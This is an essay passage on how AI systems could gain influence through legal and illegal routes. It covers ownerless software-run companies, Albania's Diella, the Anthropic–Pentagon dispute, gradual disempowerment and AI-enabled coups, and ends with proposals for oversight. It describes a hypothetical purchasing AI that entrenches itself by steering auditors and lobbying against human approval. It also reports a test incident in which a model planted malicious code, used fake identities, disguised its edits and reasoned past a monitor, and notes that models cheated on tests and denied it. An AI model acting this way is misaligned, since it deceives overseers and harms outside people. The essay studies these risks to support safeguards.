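Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, imagined a founder who sets up a company, writes an agreement requiring it to act as a program determines, and then withdraws. If the company survived without members, it would still be a legal person, able to own property and make contracts. The program would have no rights of its own but would control what the company did. Bayern was writing about Bitcoin, which had made it possible for software to hold money without a bank, and his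 examples included a program managing a network of vending machines.

Bayern's proposal is weakest in relying on a company without members, because many state statutes dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. The lawyer Matt Scherer argued from these statutes, and from case law on what a legal person is, that such a company could not last. Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) replies to him. Bayern also describes a version in which two companies are each other's only member, so each always has one. Scherer accepted that software could effectively control an LLC through a loophole of that kind.

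Their disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. In a short piece for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asked whether a company with no members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. The two hardly differ in daily business, but they might in a crisis, because the members of the second company can sometimes agree, and a court can order them to act. A company with a single owner who never interferes would be easier to set up than either, and nobody doubts that it is legal.

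*Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), by Bayern and his co-authors, examines English, German and Swiss law. Bayern thinks one permissive jurisdiction may be enough to allow software-run companies, because courts generally govern a company's internal affairs by the law of the place where it was formed. He thinks preventing them would take a fundamental overhaul of business law.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's legal argument and finds its implications alarming. Criminal law deters companies largely by threatening the people who run them, and if an entity has no human controller, there is nobody to imprison. LoPucki expects such entities to do best in crime and other antisocial business, where this immunity is the greatest advantage. Governments are poorly placed to respond because they often do not know who controls the companies they register. They also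 compete for registrations, and a company can avoid one jurisdiction's rules by moving to another.

LoPucki's warning is somewhat overstated. A court can freeze a company's assets whether or not a human runs it, and banks usually want to know which humans own or control a customer. Bayern's argument also rests on an interpretation of statutes, and a judge might refuse to recognise a company that nobody owned. Still, the problem resembles what Scheppele called a Frankenstate. Flexible company agreements, cheap registration and the recognition of foreign companies all have good justifications, and nobody adopted them with software in mind.

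### Authority delegated by a government

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister responsible for public procurement, and said tenders would become free of corruption. Diella had started as an assistant on the government's website. But under the president's decree, Rama himself was responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for how it worked.

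Diella's role in tenders was still mostly a plan a year later. In September 2026 the economy minister said the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. The agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* describes a new purchasing system that Rama presented in November. Diella would use more than 40 public registers to compile a file on each business, and would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. The government said people would still make the decisions.

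That assurance depends on which step counts as the decision. If the specification for a road contract requires equipment that only one local firm owns, the official who later picks the winner has nothing left to decide. A system that drafts specifications and scores bids could have most of the influence over who gets public money without awarding any contracts.

In Albania, people already in power seem likelier to benefit. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public funds. 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*, which relays the work of the investigative journalists' network OCCRP, reports that the state agency that built Diella is under investigation for rigged tenders. Rama answers that contracts awarded without competition fell from 31 per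 cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year, and that 23 per cent of Albanian contracts attract only one bid, against 32 per cent in the EU. These figures are weak evidence about Diella, since AI was not yet used in procurement. If the critics are right, the government used the apparent neutrality of a machine to hide its responsibility for its own choices, much as other governments have used legal form.

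### Dependence on a supplier

A supplier can influence a customer without delegated authority if the customer cannot easily leave. Suppose a ministry pays 10 million dollars a year for an AI service, and moving to another supplier would cost 30 million in new software, training and delay. The supplier can then impose new terms that cost the ministry up to 30 million before leaving becomes cheaper. If the ministry later dismisses the staff who used to do the work, moving might cost 80 million, and the supplier could demand more even if the contract stayed the same.

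A dispute between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the US Department of War, shows what such leverage looks like against a powerful state. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the department demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

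The restrictions were only written terms. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter the model or shut it down once it was in use, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, nevertheless accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

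On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The designation would mark Anthropic as a danger, even though using the Act would imply that Claude was indispensable. After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

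Both men gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase out Claude. That period may be the best available measure of the leverage, because the government needed that long to stop using a supplier it had just called a threat to national security.

The government had a serious argument that voters elect a president, not Anthropic's managers, to command the armed forces. Hegseth's under secretary, Emil Michael, also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two restrictions only if the department telephoned for approval in real time. Anthropic answered that it was not seeking a role in military decisions, that Claude was not reliable enough for the restricted uses, and that it would help the department move to another supplier. Firms can usually choose what they sell and on what terms, and the department was free to buy elsewhere.

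The courts have split over the penalty. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the wider bans. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the statute concerned sabotage by an adversary. A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

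Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A contract clause was enough to provoke a confrontation with the U.S. military, but it did not let Anthropic prevail. Hegseth said the department had many other vendors, which limited what the company could insist on. A supplier would have far more power if its competitors all insisted on the same terms or all built their products on one underlying model.

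Anthropic is the party to this dispute. Its managers chose the restrictions, signed the contracts and went to court, and Claude has no legal standing in the case. The judges still discussed the model's own behaviour, and the majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded to Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. The worry therefore applies to any supplier that replaces Anthropic, even one whose contract permits all lawful uses.

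### Influence given away

Governments and firms usually delegate work to AI willingly, because it is cheaper or better. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that enough of these choices could leave humanity without control of its own future, even without hostile AI systems or a sudden advance in AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. States have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and firms have depended on workers and customers. A government cannot function for long without its citizens' cooperation, so it has to give them something in return. If AI systems do most of the work and fill government offices, and taxes on their owners fund most of the state, the government needs its citizens much less. They compare this with countries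 that live on oil revenue, whose rulers often give the public little attention.

They apply the same reasoning to the economy and culture, and add that decline in one area speeds decline in the others. Firms that profit from automation can pay for laws that favour more of it. A firm or country that holds back risks losing to competitors that do not. Each step can be lawful and benefit the people who take it.

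The argument is strongest on incentives and weaker on timing and extent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Even when people were no longer needed, they would also keep their legal rights for some time, including the right to vote for taxes on AI or limits on its use. Kulveit and colleagues in effect reply that rights last only while somebody with power has a reason to respect them. The governments of Venezuela and Turkey support that reply, since they kept many rights in law after they had stopped respecting them, but each had a ruler who wanted more power.

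### Influence seized with AI's help

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is about such a ruler. Its premise is that a usurper needs soldiers, police and officials to seize a country. Many of them may refuse or, like Venezuela's attorney general in 2017, turn against him. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a small group could take power without their consent.

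Davidson and colleagues name three conditions that would make it easier to seize power with AI. AI systems might be openly loyal to one person, such as a head of state who orders military systems to obey him above the law. They might have a secret loyalty, built in by a developer or intruder, that would be hard to detect. Or a few people might have exclusive access to systems much more capable than anyone else's, and use them to plan, persuade or build weapons. Besides military coups, Davidson and colleagues consider elected leaders who use AI to entrench themselves, which would be autocratic legalism with fewer officials able to object. They propose safeguards that include requiring AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems.

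| | Who seeks power | What the AI does | Whom the law can hold responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Possibly nobody | The work people gave it | Many people, each for a small and usually lawful choice |
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | A leader or small group | What that group wants | The group |
| Misaligned AI acting for itself | The AI system | What serves its own goals | Whoever deployed it, who may not know |

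The difference matters for prevention. The threat of prison can deter the people in the second row, and auditors can look for whoever gains. With a misaligned AI, the person the law holds responsible may be its first victim, and asking who benefits might not reveal the cause. A secret loyalty is the closest to misalignment of Davidson and colleagues' cases, because the system would appear to serve its institution while serving something else. The same audit might detect both, but a developer who built in a loyalty would leave evidence such as emails and accomplices, while a goal that arose by accident in training would not.

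The three can also occur in sequence. A president could, for his own ends and perhaps by lawful decree, replace officials who might refuse his orders with AI systems loyal to him. If those systems turned out to be misaligned, the people who might have refused to carry out their instructions would already be gone.

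## Which of an AI's steps would be a breach that anyone could name?

Most of the legal ways an AI system could gain influence are open to anyone who gives advice, signs contracts or does delegated work. A misaligned AI that used only these methods might be as hard to accuse of a breach as a leader who amends the constitution before he acts. How far the comparison holds depends on what each of the leader's tools does for him and whether an AI has anything that could do the same.

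### Four tools and their counterparts

An elected leader starts with a mandate, and the closest equivalent for an AI is the consent of users who delegate work to it. Both are real permission, given for one purpose, that can then be used for others. Orbán treated a vote against an unpopular government as a vote for a new constitution. Similarly, a firm that lets an AI reorder printer paper may find a year later that the AI also picks its suppliers. But a user's consent covers only the user's own affairs, while an election also binds the people who voted for the other side. Users can also withdraw consent at any time, at least in principle. However, a president must win again after a few years, whereas most software permissions last until someone cancels them.

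Changing an AI's contract terms or permissions can have the same effect as a leader amending the constitution, because it changes the standard by which people will judge later acts. If a firm raises its AI's spending limit from $5,000 to $50,000, a $40,000 order that would have been unauthorised last week is now allowed. The parallel is limited because contracts remain subject to the law. Hungary's parliament could rewrite the country's highest law and stop the Constitutional Court from reviewing the substance of the change, but no contract can license fraud, and judges can refuse to enforce terms they find unfair. A contract also needs the other side's agreement, though that can be minimal, since many companies treat continued use of a service as acceptance of new terms.

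The counterpart of court packing is influence over the people who audit an AI or decide whether to keep it. The comparison is fairly close, because companies already choose and pay their own auditors, and an AI that handles a company's purchases may help choose them. But court packing is easier to see, since anyone can count the judges and look up who appointed them. A packed court's rulings are also final, whereas a company that distrusts one auditor can hire another. An AI might not need to influence the appointment if the auditor works from records that the AI produced.

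The AI equivalent of tilted election rules is control of the information people use to make choices. If a system cuts forty suppliers to three and a buyer picks the best of them, the buyer has made a real choice, but the system has made most of the decision. Hungary published its election rules, so opponents could work out how many seats winner compensation was worth. An AI's ranking may follow no rule that anyone can read, and it can differ between customers, which would make it harder to expose. It would also be easier to escape, because a buyer can phone a supplier who isn't on the list, while Hungarian voters couldn't opt out of the election law. Orbán's hold on broadcasting may therefore be a better comparison.

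### An AI that does the purchasing

Suppose a hundred furniture makers use the same AI system to buy materials from forty suppliers. One company, the operator, runs the system. Through some accident of training, the system has acquired the goal of increasing the number of suppliers that could not survive without it. Over three years it takes five steps, each of which looks the same from outside as an honest act.

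| Step | Innocent twin | Rule that might be broken | Who could sue whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. On its advice, the furniture makers let it place larger orders without human approval | Busy firms often stop approving routine orders | Fraud, if the advice rested on false savings figures | Furniture makers could sue the operator |
| 2. It ranks suppliers higher if they let it run their stock and production schedules | Such suppliers may deliver more reliably | Fiduciary duty or the contract, if the buyers had asked only for the best offer | Furniture makers could sue the operator |
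| 3. It gives all its customers similar rankings, and orders flow to fifteen suppliers | Pooled orders earn discounts | Competition law, if the customers coordinated | A competition authority or a losing supplier could act against the furniture makers and the operator |
| 4. It shortlists the auditors who will review it and selects the records they see | Purchasing departments hire auditors and send them files | Fraud, if the selection was misleading; the auditor's duty of care | Furniture makers could sue the operator or the auditor |
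| 5. It drafts the suppliers' objection to a bill that would require human approval of large orders | Businesses oppose new rules and use software to write letters | Lobbying disclosure rules, if somebody paid for an unregistered campaign | Usually only a public authority could act, against the suppliers' association |

Most people would think of fraud first, but it would be hard to apply. Fraud generally requires a person who knew that a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. If the system chose flattering records for the auditor and nobody at the operator knew, there may be no such person. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that legal concepts such as intent do not carry over straightforwardly to AI systems. If the operator had promised the furniture makers accurate records, they would do better to sue for breach of contract, which does not depend on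 what anyone knew or intended.

Fiduciary duty, the obligation to put a client's interests before one's own, fits the second step better. A human purchasing agent who steered orders to firms that depended on him would breach it, and his clients could make him hand over his gains. The system cannot owe the duty because it is not a legal person. The operator could, but software contracts often disclaim it. Even a good claim might be too small to be worth bringing. If a furniture maker spends $2 million a year and overpays by 1 per cent, it loses $20,000, which is less than a lawsuit would cost. The suppliers that lost orders have a weaker case, because no firm has a right to be chosen, just as no Hungarian newspaper had a right to state advertising.

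In 2012 Lithuania's competition authority fined thirty travel agencies and the company behind their shared booking system over a cap that the company had placed on the agencies' online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that agencies could be presumed to have joined the scheme if they knew of the message announcing the cap and did not distance themselves from it. That reasoning depends on knowledge, so a furniture maker that follows a recommendation without knowing that its rivals received the same one has not agreed to anything with them.

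### What the pooled records would reveal

Each furniture maker could check for favouritism in its own orders. Suppose each receives fifty pairs of bids a year that match on price, quality and delivery, with one bid in each pair from a supplier that depends on the system and one from a supplier that does not. An unbiased system would choose each kind about half the time. One furniture maker finds that the dependent suppliers won 30 of the 50. Chance alone would give them 30 or more about one year in ten, so the manager has little reason to complain.

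If all hundred firms pooled their records and found the same split, the dependent suppliers would have won 3,000 of 5,000 matched bids. Chance would almost never produce more than 2,600. Together, the firms would almost certainly detect a bias that none of them could have found with any confidence on its own.

The pooled figure would still not show the cause. The dependent suppliers might be better in some way that the records do not capture, or the operator might have told the system to favour them. The other steps help somewhat, because favouring suppliers that share their schedules could serve the buyers, while choosing records for the auditor and opposing human approval mainly protect the system from review. A goal of keeping the system in place would explain all five steps, but so would the operator's ordinary wish to keep its customers, and a court could not tell from the purchases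 which was the cause.

Nobody outside the operator would see all the steps. Each furniture maker would see its own orders, each supplier would see its own sales, the auditor would see a sample, and the government would see one letter from a trade association. The operator has most of the records, but it profits from the dependence, so it has little reason to look. In this respect the case resembles Scheppele's Frankenstate, whose parts are all in ordinary use somewhere, but Hungary's laws were published, so a patient critic could piece the whole together from them.

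### No mandate, but many rights

An AI cannot claim that voters chose it, which is the claim that makes autocratic legalism persuasive. Chávez could answer hostile judges with a referendum result. The survey evidence suggests that legal form mainly reassures people who already support a leader, and an AI has no party whose members want to excuse it. If the purchasing system's favouritism became known, the furniture makers could switch the system off without feeling they had overturned a vote.

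Courts have also been slow to treat an AI's output as the exercise of a right. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the defence asked an American court to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. The court declined, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. It gave serious weight to the view that protected speech must come from a human who chose to express something.

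But an AI that works through human proxies does not need a mandate, because the proxies have rights of their own. The furniture makers may buy from whomever they like, and the suppliers' association may petition the government. In one way these rights give better cover than an election victory, because a private firm need not explain why it changed its timber merchant, whereas a government usually has to explain why it enlarged a court. A law that barred the association from sending a letter because software had drafted it would restrict the speech of members who might sincerely agree with every word.

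Rights of this kind are also spread among many proxies, each of which can exercise only its own and can stop doing so. A minister or a general who defies an elected president may be disobeying a lawful order, but a furniture maker has no duty to obey its software. An AI's position would therefore depend less on legal form than on how many people could not do without it. By the third year in the example, the furniture makers could probably still leave, but the fifteen suppliers could not.

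### What AI models have done so far

AI systems that researchers have caught exceeding their permissions have behaved much more crudely than the purchasing system. The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it told seven models to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do.

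In ten of 122 attempts, the models acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used several invented online identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve it. After someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

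This was a clear breach. GitHub, the site that hosted the project, confirmed that some of the actions violated its terms of service, and planting malicious code is a crime in many countries. Posing as several people to win one person's approval has no innocent version. Its political equivalent would be stuffing a ballot box, which Orbán's government did not need to do.

The circumstances explain part of it. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an error in the instructions told the model the intended solution was off limits, which made the task very hard to complete within the rules. AISI adds that some runs went wrong even when the instructions were sound. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in other AISI tests had cheated on cyber tasks and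 that most would not admit it when asked.

The incident does have one feature that resembles legal cover, which is that Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to find out how much this belief mattered. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer.

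With about four edits, the model answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it still attacked in every sample with all 16 edits. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people.

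Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often worthless. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, though human programmers use such assistants all the time. All the reasons that the researchers classed as clearly invalid pointed towards the conclusion that allowed the attack, and they see this as support for the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning".

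Poland's government did something similar in 2016, when it kept the constitutional duty to publish judgments but adopted a reading under which the duty did not apply. It argued its case in public to persuade other people, though, whereas Mythos 5's excuses appeared in its own working notes. They could still have misled the automated monitors that companies use to read such notes. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in an earlier incident, its monitor would probably have missed the conduct because the model's bad reasoning made it look acceptable.

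Constantin reports that newer Anthropic models began the attack far less often in replays. That is encouraging, but one of them, Opus 5.5, also showed more awareness that it might be in a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the improvement.

These incidents do not show that AI systems always break rules openly rather than work within them. AISI discovered the July incident because its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. An AI that gained influence by giving popular advice would not set off such an alarm, and an exercise that lasts a few days would end before the advice had any effect. The tests are good evidence that current models can deceive people to finish a task, but almost no evidence either way about whether they would gain influence slowly and lawfully.

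### Would a law-following AI refuse?

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law require AI agents in high-stakes work, above all in government, to be built to refuse illegal orders and illegal methods. The agents themselves would have legal duties, but not the rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the idea borrows from the law of agency, which assumes that a human agent must obey the law whatever the principal wants. People who develop, possess, deploy or use such agents could also have duties.

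They doubt that suing afterwards would be enough. Illegal conduct by an AI may be hard to detect and its effects hard to prove, the company responsible may be unable to pay, and governments have various immunities. They therefore want agents tested before doing sensitive government work. They also suggest letting people cancel a disadvantageous contract if a lawbreaking AI induced them to sign it, and giving agents identifiers that show they have passed a test.

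These measures suit conduct like Mythos 5's much better than they suit the purchasing case. A law-following system would not send misleading records to an auditor, but it could take the other four steps, since, as O'Keefe and colleagues accept, "many immoral actions are legal, often rightfully so".

Hungary and Poland show the same limit. A law-following system protects legality, but it protects constitutionalism only as far as written rules do. In charge of Poland's official journal, it would have published the Constitutional Tribunal's judgment of March 2016. In Hungary, it would have carried out one lawful change after another.

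A law-following agent would also have to decide what the law means. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule, leaving out predictions that rest on bribery or intimidation. From 2017, an agent that predicted the rulings of Poland's Tribunal would have sided with the government. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a single judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. A leader would then gain more from packing a court than today, because no official would be left to disagree with its rulings.

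The proposal also assumes that developers can make an AI follow the law, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that current techniques do not guarantee this. A test that only asked Mythos 5 whether attacking the maintainer was acceptable could have misled examiners, because its answers would often have been right. Examiners would have to watch what an agent does in long, difficult tasks and judge whether its legal reasoning is an honest attempt to apply the rule or an excuse.

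Some participants at the 2025 workshop on the subject also feared that giving AI duties would draw attention away from its developers. Others thought that judging an AI fairly would mean giving it some rights, such as a right of appeal. But participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the usual conditions for fiduciary duties, which suggests that their providers might owe such duties to users. Fiduciary duties would help the furniture makers more than a duty to follow the law, since favouring dependent suppliers without the buyers' informed consent would become a breach that any buyer could name. These duties would not help the suppliers that lost orders, because a fiduciary owes loyalty only to its own clients.

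### Disclosure, registers and cumulative review

Disclosing AI involvement would help at the fifth step. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It generally doesn't cover a trade association that signs a letter drafted by an AI. Extending the duty to such letters would achieve little if associations had to disclose only that they had used AI, since most of them soon will have. An official would learn much more from the name of the system and its operator, especially if these were the same for forty letters that seemed independent.

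Ownership registers record who owns or controls companies, which makes it harder to run a company with no identifiable human behind it. Britain's, which began in 2016, covers anyone with more than a quarter of the shares and anyone else with significant influence or control. In the purchasing case, a register would show nothing unusual, because the system holds no shares and the same families still own the fifteen suppliers. A register would help if the operator began buying the suppliers, but it does not record dependence that comes from orders.

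A review of cumulative influence would examine the steps together. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that laws written for people may not cover acts that are harmless when a person does them but damaging when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. For example, one purchasing manager who favors certain firms does little harm, but a system that ranks suppliers for a whole industry can determine which of them survive.

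Regulators already do something like this in other fields. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, American competition authorities can consider a series of acquisitions as a whole, and EU financial supervisors can now oversee technology companies that many banks depend on. A body with similar powers could collect the records of all hundred furniture makers and compare the matched bids.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naïve to assume that the legal order will adapt to very capable AI by itself, and cumulative review would need new legislation in most industries. It would also have drawbacks. Firms would have to hand over confidential records, and a system that had become popular because it was good would get the same scrutiny as one that was making others dependent on it. The reviewers might use AI to read the records, perhaps the same model that did the purchasing.

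Reviewers would not need to settle what the system was trying to do. Varol's test for a change in the law is whether it makes a ruling party harder to replace, and reviewers could ask the same about the purchasing system. If the furniture makers could move to another system within a month and the fifteen suppliers could find other customers, the reviewers could leave the system alone. If leaving would bankrupt the suppliers, the reviewers could require the furniture makers to place some of their orders through a rival. They could do this whether the dependence came from a misaligned AI or an ambitious operator, or developed without anyone planning it.
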